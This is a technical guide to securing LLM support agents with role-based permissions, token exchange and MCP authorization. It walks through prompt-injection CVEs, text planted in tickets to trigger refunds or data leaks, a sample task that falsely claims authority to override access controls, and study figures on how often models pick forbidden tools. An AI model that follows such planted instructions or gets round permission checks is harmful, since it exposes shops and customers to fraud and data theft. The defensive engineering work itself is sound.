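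Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* also gives 4.9 and rates the impact as low, because the documentation for the class already requires appropriate role-based access control and because an attacker needs an exposed endpoint that accepts user input. A public chat window provides such an endpoint. The lower score is reasonable for a team that followed the documentation, but 9.8 is more accurate for one that connected its chat assistant through an administrator's account.

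LlamaIndex's `JSONalyzeQueryEngine` has a model write SQL to answer questions about JSON data. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-12911 Detail* (2025), prompt injection can lead to arbitrary file creation and denial of service, so the damage could extend beyond the data the user asked about.

The sources disagree on which version fixes the vulnerability. NVD gives 0.5.1, while GitLab's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025) gives 0.12.3 for the `llama-index` package. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-12911*, the fix moved the engine to LlamaIndex's experimental package, so the two numbers may belong to different packages. A team that still uses the engine should check which package it comes from, especially because LlamaIndex's security policy excludes experimental code.

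An injected prompt could exploit a LangChain flaw from December 2025 even if the agent had no dangerous tools. LangChain can convert its objects to text for storage and rebuild them later, and it marks these objects with a special key. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), versions before 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 didn't escape this key in ordinary data, so LangChain could mistake an attacker's data for one of its own objects. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025) reports that prompt injection could place such data in the metadata of a model's response. Loading that data could then expose secrets such as API keys and might even run code. Permission checks on tool calls wouldn't prevent this because the harm occurs when the application loads saved data, so the remedy is to upgrade LangChain.

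The last LangChain entry, Averlon's *CVE-2025-46059*, describes an indirect prompt injection through LangChain's Gmail tools, in which a crafted email could lead to code execution, and scores it 9.8. The supplier disputes the entry, saying the code execution came from user-written code that ignored LangChain's security practices.

The same problem affected Langroid, another framework for building language-model applications. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25879* describes how Langroid's SQL agent ran queries that prompt injection could influence. This is dangerous when the agent's database role can run code or reach the file system.

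Upgrading fixes the flaw that an entry describes, but it doesn't narrow the permissions of a database account or payment key, so a shop running the newest version of everything can still pay the refund in ticket 4830.

These studies and entries show that an injected prompt can lead to a real action, and under what conditions. They do not show how often attackers use this method, and none documents an attacker making a LangChain or LlamaIndex agent act in a live business.

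### Low success rates and repeated attempts

The nearest evidence from a real system is a security test that extracted information from an assistant but didn't make it carry out an action. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a client's LangChain support assistant before its public release. The first 129 attempts to extract information failed, so a team that stopped after 100 would have recorded a success rate of zero. After the testers changed their approach, attempt 131 produced a leak. They later obtained the assistant's tool calls, including the arguments, and internal procedures written for support staff.

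Published attack success rates for well-defended agents are now low. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports that attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time with its defence in place, in each of its four main test settings. But an attacker who can open tickets for free can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.63% per attempt, that chance is 47% over 100 attempts.

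| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| - | - | - | - |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the table is only a rough guide. Wording that fails once against a given model is likely to fail again, so sending it a hundred times may achieve nothing. But an attacker can learn from each failure, as Quarkslab's testers did, and reuse whatever eventually works. A benchmark's rate also averages over many attacks and tasks, while an attacker needs only the best attack for one shop.

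The attacker may not have to send many messages. If they plant a sentence in a popular help article, every `search_help` call that returns the article to an agent is another attempt. If 50 workers each retrieve it twice a day, one edit produces 100 attempts a day. Hostile tickets are easier to notice, because someone has to open dozens of them, and a person or program looking for that pattern can see it.

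How much a low success rate helps therefore depends on what one successful attack can do. The shop may accept one success in several hundred attempts if the attack only produces a misleading summary, but it probably shouldn't if a single success can pay out any amount. A permission check, by contrast, refuses the trainee's refund on the thousandth attempt just as it did on the first.

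## Writing the roles and permissions

A permission check can refuse the trainee's refund only if someone has written down which roles may issue refunds. The support desk's policy fits in one small table. The formal model of RBAC defines how to read that table, in particular what happens when a user holds several roles.

### The standard model

David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn of NIST formalised RBAC in 1992, according to ANSI's *Role Based Access Control*. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) then set out a family of models, from simple to elaborate. A merged version of the two became a US standard, ANSI/INCITS 359, in 2004. Its current edition dates from 2012, and the standards committee reaffirmed it in 2022. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), the public draft that led to the standard, gives the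 full definitions.

The basic model has four sets:

- **Users** are people. Both papers note that the definition could include autonomous agents, but leave them out for simplicity.
- **Roles** are job functions, such as `support`.
- **Permissions** are approvals to perform an operation on one or more objects. At the support desk, the operation is a tool, and the object is the ticket, order or customer it acts on.
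- **Sessions** are periods of work. Each session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of her roles in it.

Two relations connect these sets. User assignment, *UA*, is a list of pairs of users and roles. Permission assignment, *PA*, is a list of pairs of permissions and roles. A user can have many roles and a role many users, and the same holds for permissions. The active roles of a session *s* must be among those that *UA* gives its user. The access rule is then:

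```text
perms(s)    = union of { p : (p, r) ∈ PA } over every role r active in s
allow(s, p) if and only if p ∈ perms(s)
```

Because the rule takes a union and permissions in this model are always positive, activating another role can add permissions but never remove any. To stop a worker from issuing refunds, a shop has to take away the role that grants that permission, because an extra role called `no_refunds` can't cancel it.

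Many systems add a hierarchy where a senior role inherits the permissions of its juniors. At the support desk, `manager` inherits from `support`, which inherits from `viewer`. Each permission then needs only one entry, under the most junior role that should have it. A user may also activate any role junior to her own, so a manager can open a session as a viewer without a separate assignment.

Separation of duty prevents one person from combining powers that would make fraud easy. Ferraiolo and colleagues write each rule as a set of roles and a number *n*. Under a static rule, no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. Under a dynamic rule, a user may hold them but not activate *n* or more in one session. In their example, a cashier who is also a supervisor must drop the cashier role, which forces her to close the cash drawer, before she can approve corrections to it.

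Suppose the shop wants refunds reviewed by someone who can't issue them. It can't make `support` and `manager` mutually exclusive, because every manager inherits the support role, and the draft standard doesn't allow mutually exclusive roles within one chain of inheritance. The shop would need a role outside the chain, say `auditor`, and the static rule ({`support`, `auditor`}, 2). The rule also covers managers through inheritance. It fails if one person has two accounts, as Sandhu and colleagues warn, so shared logins at the front desk would defeat it.

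### The support desk's roles

The shop's permission matrix has one row for each tool. The last column describes an agent that only answers tickets, and that agent's limits apply to everyone who uses it.

| Tool | Viewer | Support | Manager | Ticket-answering agent |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| `search_help` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `read_ticket` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `reply_ticket` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
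| `read_customer` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `issue_refund` | No | Up to 100 euros | Up to 1,000 euros | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `export_customers` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `delete_customer` | No | No | No | No |
| Tools allowed | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The permissions allow 14 of the 24 possible role-tool pairs across the three roles. Without permission checks, every role could use every tool. The count weights all pairs equally, though removing trainees' access to refunds matters far more than removing their access to help articles would.

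Viewers get two tools that change nothing and send nothing out. Text planted in a ticket can still distort the summary a trainee reads, but it can't trigger a payment. No role may run `delete_customer`. A manager who has to erase a record does it on the shop's administration page, where she picks the customer herself. The developers could also remove the function from the agent's code. As long as it is there, its row in the matrix shows that the refusal is deliberate, and a test can check that calls to it are refused.

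Sessions help against the planted 380-euro refund in ticket 4830, which a role check allows when a manager asks for the summary. If she has only `support` active, the refund is over the limit, and if she has only `viewer` active, the refund tool isn't available. Managers should start each chat in a junior role and switch up when they need to. The switch belongs in the interface, for example in a menu, because if the model could activate a role by calling a tool, text in a ticket could lead it to do so.

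The `support` role still has both `read_customer` and `reply_ticket`, so a planted instruction could cause one customer's address to be sent to another. Support staff need both tools to do their jobs. Closing this gap requires a rule about which customer the worker may look up, which roles alone can't express.

### The agent's own ceiling

The shop can give the agent a role too, which limits what it may do for any user. For example, a manager may export the customer list elsewhere, but she doesn't need the ticket-answering agent to do it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes such roles as a durable upper bound. An agent with the paper's example role, `DataReader`, couldn't call a tool that writes data even if its plan included one. The limit is part of the program that the shop deploys, and the model can't change it.

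The permissions in effect for session *s* and agent *a* are the intersection of the two sets:

```text
effective(s, a) = perms(s) ∩ perms(a)
```

Microsoft applies the same rule to applications that act for a signed-in user. In an example from Microsoft's *Permissions overview*, an application with permission to read all files acts on behalf of a user named Tom and can read only the files that Tom can already open. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that an administrator who grants such a broad permission is judging the application and not its users.

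Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a working demonstration with AI agents. Bob belongs to the finance and administration departments and can open three of five documents. When he works through an agent limited to finance and engineering, he keeps only his finance access and can open two documents, the financial report and a public summary. Another agent has access to every department, but it can't show Bob the personnel guidelines because he isn't allowed to see them himself.

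The shop could combine the two sets of permissions in other ways. For the ticket-answering agent, each rule leaves the following number of tools:

| Rule | Viewer | Support | Manager |
| - | - | - | - |
| User's permissions alone | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent's permissions alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Union of the two | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Intersection of the two | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the check considers only the agent's permissions, a trainee gains `read_customer` and `reply_ticket`. She can then get a customer's address through the agent, although she has no right to see it herself. This is another case of the confused deputy, this time without an attacker. Taking the union of the user's and the agent's permissions gives the trainee the same two tools and also leaves the manager with all seven, so the ceiling doesn't limit anyone.

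In an example from WorkOS, a company that sells login and access-control software, an agent answers a developer who isn't allowed to read secrets by posting a live payment key to a chat channel with fifty members. Two separate checks passed because the agent was allowed to read secrets and the developer was allowed to post in the channel.

Checking only the user's permissions is safe for the trainee but risky for the manager, because planted text that reaches her session could make the agent call any of her seven tools, including `send_email`. Intersecting her permissions with the agent's leaves four tools. For a general agent allowed all seven, the intersection would leave each role exactly what the matrix grants.

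When one agent passes work to another, Red Hat's demonstration allows only the permissions that everyone in the chain has, so a handover can never add permissions. This stops a trainee from reaching a refund agent through a reading agent, but it also blocks some legitimate refunds. If the ticket-answering agent hands a support worker over to a refund agent, the refund fails even if the worker is entitled to make it, because the first agent's ceiling excludes the refund tool. Raising that ceiling would fix the problem but would also loosen the limit on what the first agent can do. It is probably better for the worker to open the refund agent herself, in a new conversation without the ticket's text.

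Red Hat's policy also rejects any request that isn't tied to a user. To have an agent sort tickets overnight, a team can register the job as a user with its own limited role.

### The policy as code

The matrix translates into a few lines of Python that don't depend on either framework:

```python
ROLE_TOOLS = {
    "viewer": {"search_help", "read_ticket"},
    "support": {"reply_ticket", "read_customer", "issue_refund"},
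    "manager": {"send_email", "export_customers"},
}
INHERITS = {"manager": "support", "support": "viewer"}
REFUND_LIMIT = {"support": 100, "manager": 1000}   # euros per refund

AGENT_TOOLS = {
    "ticket_answering": {"search_help", "read_ticket",
                         "read_customer", "reply_ticket"},
    "general": {"search_help", "read_ticket", "reply_ticket",
                "read_customer", "issue_refund", "send_email",
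                "export_customers"},
}

def role_tools(role):
    tools = set()
    while role:
        tools |= ROLE_TOOLS.get(role, set())
        role = INHERITS.get(role)
    return tools

def allowed(active_roles, agent, tool):
    user_tools = set()
    for role in active_roles:
        user_tools |= role_tools(role)
    return tool in user_tools & AGENT_TOOLS.get(agent, set())

def refund_limit(active_roles):
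    return max((REFUND_LIMIT.get(r, 0) for r in active_roles), default=0)
```

The roles and the agent's name have to come from the application, never from the model's arguments. If a role, agent or tool is unknown, the lookup fails or returns an empty set, and the call is refused. A misspelt role name therefore grants no access, though it may block someone who should have it.

`refund_limit` takes the highest limit among the active roles, just as the access rule takes the union of their permissions. If it took the lowest, a manager who also had `support` active could refund only 100 euros.

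### Limits on amounts and totals

`allowed` only answers whether a worker may issue refunds. The amount needs its own check, which combines the role's limit with the cap at the order's price. A third limit covers the worker's total for the day:

```python
if not 0 < amount <= min(role_limit, not_yet_refunded, left_today):
    raise PermissionError("Refund refused")
```

Python's floating-point numbers include NaN ("not a number"), and every size comparison with it is false. A check written as `if amount > limit` would therefore let NaN through, but this check rejects it, along with zero and negative amounts.

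The daily total matters because the limit of 100 euros applies to each call. Twenty refunds of 100 euros on twenty orders would each stay within it but together cost the shop 2,000 euros, twice what a manager may refund at once. An agent working through a queue of tickets could issue them in a few minutes. Sandhu and colleagues treat control over sequences of operations as outside RBAC, though they say developers can build it on top. The shop has to store how much each worker has already refunded that day and count that amount when checking a new refund.

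With a daily limit of 300 euros per support worker, the fourth refund of 100 euros fails. If 50 workers each read tickets with the same planted text, the shop could still lose 15,000 euros in a day, so it also needs a daily limit for the whole desk. The shop should track each worker's total by the user ID from the runtime context, because a counter tied to the conversation would reset with every new chat.

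Simultaneous tool calls can also exceed a limit. Suppose a worker has 100 euros left of a daily refund limit and the model requests two refunds of 100 euros together. Both checks may read the stored total before either payment changes it, and both pass. The code should reserve the amount in the same database transaction that reads the total, then pay, and release the reservation only if the payment definitely failed.

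Tools that read data also need limits on total use. A support worker can't run `export_customers`, but an agent can collect the same list by calling `read_customer` for each customer number in turn. A limit of, say, 60 records an hour would hardly affect normal work and would make copying the list slow and easy to notice. *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*, from Auth0, which sells access-control software, also recommends rate limits and cost budgets for each identity.

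### Narrow tools and explicit grants

A permission matrix can only distinguish between actions that its tools keep separate. If the shop replaced `read_customer` with a `run_sql` tool that accepts any database query, denying access to `delete_customer` would not stop a support worker's agent from deleting customers, because it could send a `DELETE` statement through `run_sql`.

Sandhu and colleagues give the example of an accounting program, in which an administrator should be able to let a role credit an account without letting it debit one. This requires two separate operations. For the support desk, the developers would replace `run_sql` with functions such as `get_order_status(order_id)` and `list_open_tickets()`, each with a fixed query inside. Someone has to write and maintain these functions, and staff will sometimes have a question that none of them covers. An analyst who needs to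 run arbitrary queries is better off with a separate agent that uses a read-only database account.

In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) object that current agents get access to either all of a service or none of it. A user who wants an agent to add one calendar event has to let it read, change and delete every other event. In their framework, a permission pairs an action with a set of resources, such as reading the events of 15 October 2026. Creating is a separate action from writing, so an agent can add an event without being able to alter the rest. The framework intercepts each call, works out which permissions the call needs, and lets it proceed only if the granted permissions cover all of them.

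This precision depends on the service's developers correctly stating which resources each call touches, since the framework relies on their statement. The support desk similarly depends on an accurate inventory of what each function does.

The matrix should list what each role may do (an allowlist), not what it may not do (a denylist). Suppose the developers add a ninth tool, `apply_discount`, and forget to update the policy. Under an allowlist, 14 of the 27 role-tool pairs are open and nobody can use the new tool, so a manager complains the same day. Under a denylist, 17 pairs are open because all three roles can use it, and trainees can give discounts until somebody notices. Renaming a tool causes the same problem. If `issue_refund` becomes `refund_order`, a denylist that still has the old name no longer blocks the tool.

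Wildcards in an allowlist can grant unintended access because they also match tools added later. For example, a role allowed `read_*` would gain access to a new tool named `read_payment_keys`. Some systems go further than an allowlist per role and grant an agent permissions only when a task needs them, as OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* describes.

### Role explosion, attributes and relationships

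Three roles are easy to review, but a growing shop tends to add more. If it opens in four countries with three product lines, and each worker may see only customers from her own country and line, the shop needs 36 roles (3 original roles × 4 countries × 3 lines) when it controls access with roles alone. They would have names like `support_france_kitchen`. Separate roles for day and night shifts would double the total to 72, and a fifth country would then add another 18. Administrators call this role explosion. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues described systems with hundreds or thousands of roles and called managing them a formidable task.

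Many teams avoid the work of defining separate roles by creating one broad role and giving it to everybody. Auth0 considers this a particular risk with agents, because a task that begins with reading may soon need to write. But an agent doesn't need a new role at each step if the roles describe the person and the deployed program, since neither changes during a conversation. A single agent that does everything is more likely to be given a broad role, which is a reason to deploy several agents with tighter limits on their permissions.

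Attribute-based access control (ABAC), which NIST describes in Special Publication 800-162, avoids multiplying roles by comparing attributes. It grants or denies access based on properties of the user, the object and the situation, as two NIST scientists explain to Daly in *Active Cyber Interviews NIST Scientists on the Next Generation Access Control Standard*. The shop keeps its three roles and adds two conditions, that the customer's country and product line must both match the worker's. It can then add a fifth country without changing the policy.

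The conditions are only as reliable as the data they compare. If the shop allowed larger refunds on tickets marked "urgent" and let customers set that mark when they opened a ticket, an attacker would set it to qualify for a larger refund. Attributes used in a permission check should come from records that neither customers nor the model can edit.

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) grants access based on links between particular users and objects. OpenFGA is an open-source ReBAC system. In its *Authorization for MCP Servers*, users belong to groups, groups have roles, and roles have a `can_call` relation to tools. A grant can also expire, so a user might be allowed to call a tool for only an hour. Another relation controls what a tool returns, so two roles can both call `get_documents` while only administrators see private documents.

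| Model | Decides by | Example at the support desk | Main difficulty |
| - | - | - | - |
| RBAC | The user's active roles | Support staff may issue refunds | Roles multiply when rules depend on data |
| ABAC | Properties of user, object and situation | Workers see customers from their own country | Every property must be correct and available at each call |
| ReBAC | Links between users and objects | A worker sees customers whose tickets she handles | The links must be kept current, and each lookup takes time |

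If a role name contains a value from the database, such as a country or a shift, that value probably belongs in a condition as an attribute. A rule about one worker and one customer should be based on the relationship between them. A few such rules can be written in ordinary Python, and a policy engine can handle a larger number.

Attributes should only narrow what a role grants. According to Route Fifty (2011), the standards committee was considering a revision in which the role sets the maximum privileges and individual circumstances refine them. If attributes can also add permissions, a reviewer can't tell from the matrix what a trainee might be able to do.

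One relationship rule is worth adding to the support desk at the start. It limits `read_customer` to the customer whose ticket the worker has open. The application takes the ticket from the worker's screen and passes it in the runtime context. If someone plants instructions in a ticket, the agent can then read only the record of the customer who opened that ticket, and the same rule on `reply_ticket` lets it send the record only to that customer. Managers can still use the administration page to look up any customer.

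## Choosing where the check runs and whose credentials the tool uses

Under the shop's permission matrix, a trainee can't issue refunds. The developers can apply that rule in the system prompt, in the list of tools the model receives, when the model calls a tool, or in the system behind the tool. Suppose again that a trainee types "refund 40 euros on order 7731".

If the rule that viewers may not issue refunds is only in the system prompt, the model will usually decline, but the refund goes through whenever it doesn't. With tool-list filtering, the application removes `issue_refund` before it calls the model, so the model cannot choose it. With a call-time check, the model may request the refund, but the shop's code looks up the trainee's role and does not run the function. If the restriction is in the refund service, the function runs and contacts the service with the trainee's own credential,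 which the service rejects.

| Place | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
| - | - | - | - |
| System prompt | Many improper requests | Any request where the model doesn't follow the rule | Tokens in every model call |
| Tool list | The model choosing a forbidden tool from the list | Bad arguments, and calls that name a hidden tool anyway | A separate list for each user |
| Moment of the call | Forbidden tools and forbidden arguments | Code that reaches the function by another route | A role lookup before each call |
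| System behind the tool | Forbidden actions by any route, including a bug in the agent | Actions in systems that can't tell the shop's users apart | Separate credentials or database rules for users |

Only the call-time check is essential for the shop. It evaluates the user, the tool and the arguments together, and it works even if the payment provider has no accounts for the shop's staff. Back-end permissions are the best second layer because they still apply when a developer forgets the check in a new function. Filtering the tool list mostly prevents wasted requests, and the prompt is useful for telling the model how to explain a refusal.

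### How often models ignore a rule in the prompt

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared putting a rule in the prompt with filtering the tool list. The test used 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each assigned to a domain such as payments or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand in which an agent for one domain received a request that called for a tool from another. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay a $5,000 refund.

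Three models attempted each task under three conditions. In the first two, they received between 71 and 182 tools from both domains, either with no guidance or with a system prompt that named the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tools) first removed the other domain's tools. The table shows how often each model selected an unauthorized tool.

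| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtered tool list |
| - | - | - | - |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models in the "no guidance" column had no rule to break, so those figures mainly show how well the forbidden tools suited the requests. The middle column shows how well a prompt works as a restriction. An explicit allowlist helped Llama a lot and Qwen only a little, and no model's figure fell to zero.

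Failure rates also varied with the kind of request. When tasks falsely claimed authority, Claude Haiku 4.5 selected an unauthorized tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the allowlist. Qwen did worst when the task only implied the forbidden action, failing 58% of the time with the allowlist. Llama and Haiku never failed with the allowlist when a harmless first request led up to a forbidden one.

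The zeros in the third column occur because a model can't select an unauthorized tool from a list that contains none. They confirm that the filter removed the right tools but provide no information about the models.

The other figures come from a single-author preprint that tested three small models, two open and one commercial, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task, so they couldn't decline or ask a question, which probably raised the failure rates. The tasks were deliberately adversarial, and Uppala tried only one wording of the allowlist. A newer model with a better prompt might fail much less often, but a developer would have to measure that for each model and again after each upgrade.

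Filtering added little delay. The proxy's median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took under 4.5 milliseconds. Most of that time went to the database lookup. These measurements come from one machine without real network delays. Uppala estimates that naming 500 tools in the prompt's allowlist would use about 25,000 tokens per request.

### What filtering does to ordinary requests

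Uppala then let the models decide whether to call a tool, and gave them 140 requests their permitted tools could handle and 100 that those tools couldn't.

| Model | Permitted tasks done correctly: no guidance | With allowlist in prompt | With filtered list | No tool called on impossible tasks: allowlist | Filtered list |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 13% | 29% |
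| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% | 35% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 99% | 99% |

Filtering improved Llama's results on permitted tasks but lowered Qwen's by about 12 percentage points compared with the allowlist. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in visible tools and reports that the proxy never refused a permitted call. Haiku's low scores may reflect a tendency to answer without calling a tool, as it did on nearly all the impossible tasks.

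Even with a filtered list, Llama called some tool in 71% of the impossible tasks. At the support desk, a worker without `send_email` might ask the agent to write to the courier company about a lost parcel. The model could use `reply_ticket` instead and send the customer the shop's complaint about the courier. The worker's role allows that call, so a permission check wouldn't stop it. The system prompt can reduce such mistakes by instructing the model to report when no tool fits the request.

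### Why the call still needs its own check

Uppala's proxy checks the role again when a tool call arrives, because the model can name a tool that wasn't on its list. It might generate a real tool's name by chance, or copy `issue_refund` from a planted ticket or from an earlier turn when the user had a different role. If the developer filters only the list sent to the model, the framework may still hold all eight functions and run the one the model names.

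A filtered tool list also can't limit arguments. A support worker needs `issue_refund` on her list, so only a later check can refuse an amount above 100 euros. The list may also be out of date if her role changes between when the application builds it and when the agent calls the tool.

The check has to cover every call to the function. If a nightly script imports `issue_refund` directly, a check in the agent's middleware never runs. Putting the check inside the function covers the script's calls as well, but the script then has to supply an identity.

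### The confused deputy

All these checks determine whether a tool may run. The tool still needs a credential for the system it calls, and if it uses a service credential, that system can identify only the application, not the user. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of the resulting problem. It describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

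Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it the right to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

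Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed its own rights to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but had no way to indicate which it was using. The user supplied only a file name, and the compiler's own rights allowed it to write to that file.

`read_customer` works the same way when it uses the shop's database account. The customer number comes from a conversation that a worker or a hostile ticket can influence, but the database checks only the shop account's permissions, so it can't refuse a request for a record the worker isn't allowed to read.

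Hardy explains why the obvious repair, adding checks to the deputy, is hard to maintain. The compiler's output code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when the company later gave the compiler extra rights. A list of forbidden file names would also need an update for every new sensitive file. The shop has the same maintenance problem if `read_customer`, `export_customers` and every later function must each repeat the rules about who may see which customer.

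Tymshare first let programs state which of their two authorities they were using for a request, but some programs soon needed more than two. The shop can similarly read customer records with the worker's credential and write its own log with the service credential. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant access to it. The support desk approximates a capability when the application passes the ticket from the worker's screen to `read_customer`, so the model never has to supply a customer number.

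A tool that runs with the user's credential can do only what that user is allowed to do, but an instruction planted in a manager's session can still make the agent act with the manager's rights.

### Passing a worker's rights to the database

For `read_customer`, the worker's identity has to travel from her login to the database without passing through the model. This takes four steps.

**1. The worker logs in.** The shop's login service authenticates her and gives the application an access token, often a JSON Web Token (JWT). A JWT is a signed set of statements, called claims, including who issued the token, who it is about, which application should accept it and when it expires.

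**2. The application verifies the token.** A valid signature alone isn't enough, because the login service signs tokens for other applications too. With the Python library PyJWT, the check looks like this:

```python
claims = jwt.decode(
    token, public_key, algorithms=["RS256"],
    issuer="shop-login", audience="support-desk",
    options={"require": ["exp", "sub"]},
)
user_id = claims["sub"]
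```

Ready-made helpers may check less. According to *Secure a LangChain app with Permit.io*, a tutorial from a company that sells access-control software, the company's LangChain tool for validating tokens checks neither the issuer nor the audience. The tool rejects tokens that name an audience, so the tutorial tells developers to omit that claim from the test token. A team that omits it in production too can't tell whether a token was meant for its application.

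**3. The application exchanges the token.** OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, has an extension for this, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define and which engineers usually call RFC 8693. The application authenticates itself to the authorization server (the service that issues tokens) and sends these fields:

```text
grant_type          urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
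subject_token       the worker's access token
subject_token_type  urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token         the agent's own token
actor_token_type    urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience            customer-data
scope               customers:read
```

If the server's policy allows the exchange, it returns a new token for the customer-data service, with claims such as these:

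```json
{"iss": "shop-login", "sub": "worker-17", "aud": "customer-data",
 "scope": "customers:read", "exp": 1795000060,
 "act": {"sub": "ticket-answering-agent"}}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the worker, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. Without `act`, the exchange produces impersonation, in which the data service can't tell the agent from the worker. Delegation suits the support desk better because it lets the data service apply the agent's ceiling and record both identities. In the standard's example, the new token lasts 60 seconds, so a thief would have little time to use it.

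**4. The back end enforces the worker's rights.** The customer-data service verifies the new token and passes the worker's ID to the database for one transaction. If workers may only see customers from their own country, PostgreSQL can apply that rule to every row:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY same_country ON customers FOR SELECT
  USING (country = (SELECT country FROM workers
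                    WHERE id = current_setting('app.user_id')));
```

Even if a bug in `read_customer` lets it request any customer number, the database then returns nothing for a customer from another country. The account that runs the query must not own the table, because PostgreSQL by default exempts owners from these policies. The service must also set `app.user_id` for each transaction, or a reused connection could keep the previous worker's identity. The tools need fixed queries, because anyone who can run arbitrary SQL in that connection could change `app.user_id`.

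Lee's *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control* describes a demonstration by the database company Neo4j in which the back end filters results according to who is asking. Three people ask an assistant the same question about a company, and the assistant sends the same query each time. A manager gets everything, an analyst gets internal and public documents without the private commentary, and an outside reader gets only public documents. An earlier version of the assistant used one fixed credential, so all three would have received the same answer.

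Lee skips the exchange and forwards the user's original token to the database. This is simpler, but every server along the way holds a token that also works elsewhere. Lee's demonstration connects the assistant to the database through an MCP server, and MCP's current rules forbid such a server from forwarding the token it received.

Some back ends can't check each worker's permissions. The shop's payment provider, for example, accepts one key and has no accounts for the shop's staff. The developers can put that key in a small refund service that verifies the worker's exchanged token, checks the refund against her limit and only then contacts the provider. The agent's process never holds the payment key, so code running there can't bypass the limit.

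### MCP's authorization rules

If some of the shop's tools run on MCP servers, the rules for their tokens are in the protocol's July 2026 revision, which WorkOS describes as current in September. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a developer can't assume that a server checks anything. The specification covers servers that the agent reaches over HTTP. A server running as a local process should instead take its credentials from its environment, which usually gives everyone who uses that process the same rights.

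When an MCP server follows the specification, the client sends an access token with every HTTP request. The client must name the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different recipient. To call another system, the MCP server needs a separate token for that system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids forwarding the client's token but doesn't prescribe how to obtain the separate one in the user's name; token exchange is one way. A blog post from May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), describes companies as improvising this step and notes an open request for the protocol to support token exchange explicitly.

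The July revision also tightened the rules for clients that use several authorization servers. Clients must not reuse credentials from one server with another, according to Model Context Protocol's changelog (2026), and the Agentic AI Foundation adds that they must check which server sent an authorization response when the response includes that information. Without these rules, if a shop's agent connects to tools from several companies, one company could try to collect another's codes or tokens.

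Tokens carry scopes, labels such as `customers:read` for what the token may do. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should return an error that names the missing scope. A client acting for a user should then request a new token with both the old and new scopes, so tokens can grow broader during a session. Planted text can also trigger such a request by leading the model to call a more powerful tool. The authorization server should refuse any scope outside the worker's role, whatever prompted the request.

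The specification leaves the server's developers to decide which scope a tool needs and which roles should have it, so the shop still needs its permission matrix.

### Calls between agents, scheduled runs and revoked roles

When one agent calls another, each can exchange the token again. The newest token names the current agent in its `act` claim and can list earlier agents inside that claim. Under Jones and colleagues' rules, however, the receiving system bases its decision only on the token's main claims and the current agent, and the earlier agents are included only for information.

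This differs from the rule in Red Hat's demonstration, where a request gets only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain. To combine the two, the authorization server has to narrow the token at each exchange. If the ticket-answering agent holds a token for `orders:read`, the server shouldn't let a refund agent exchange it for one with `refunds:write`. Token exchange allows this narrowing but doesn't require it, so the shop has to configure and test the rule. Uppala's proxy doesn't cover a second agent with broader permissions either.

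No user is logged in when the overnight ticket-sorting job runs, but the job has its own limited role and can get tokens in its own name. If it used the credentials of the developer who set it up, it would have far more access than it needs, and the log would attribute its actions to the developer.

If a manager schedules a report for herself, the job can act in her name using a refresh token, which lets an application obtain new access tokens after she has logged out. Jones and colleagues mention such offline cases as a reason to issue a refresh token. A stolen refresh token may work for weeks, so the shop should store it encrypted, limit its scopes to what the report needs, and look up her role each time the job starts. If she has left the company, the job should fail.

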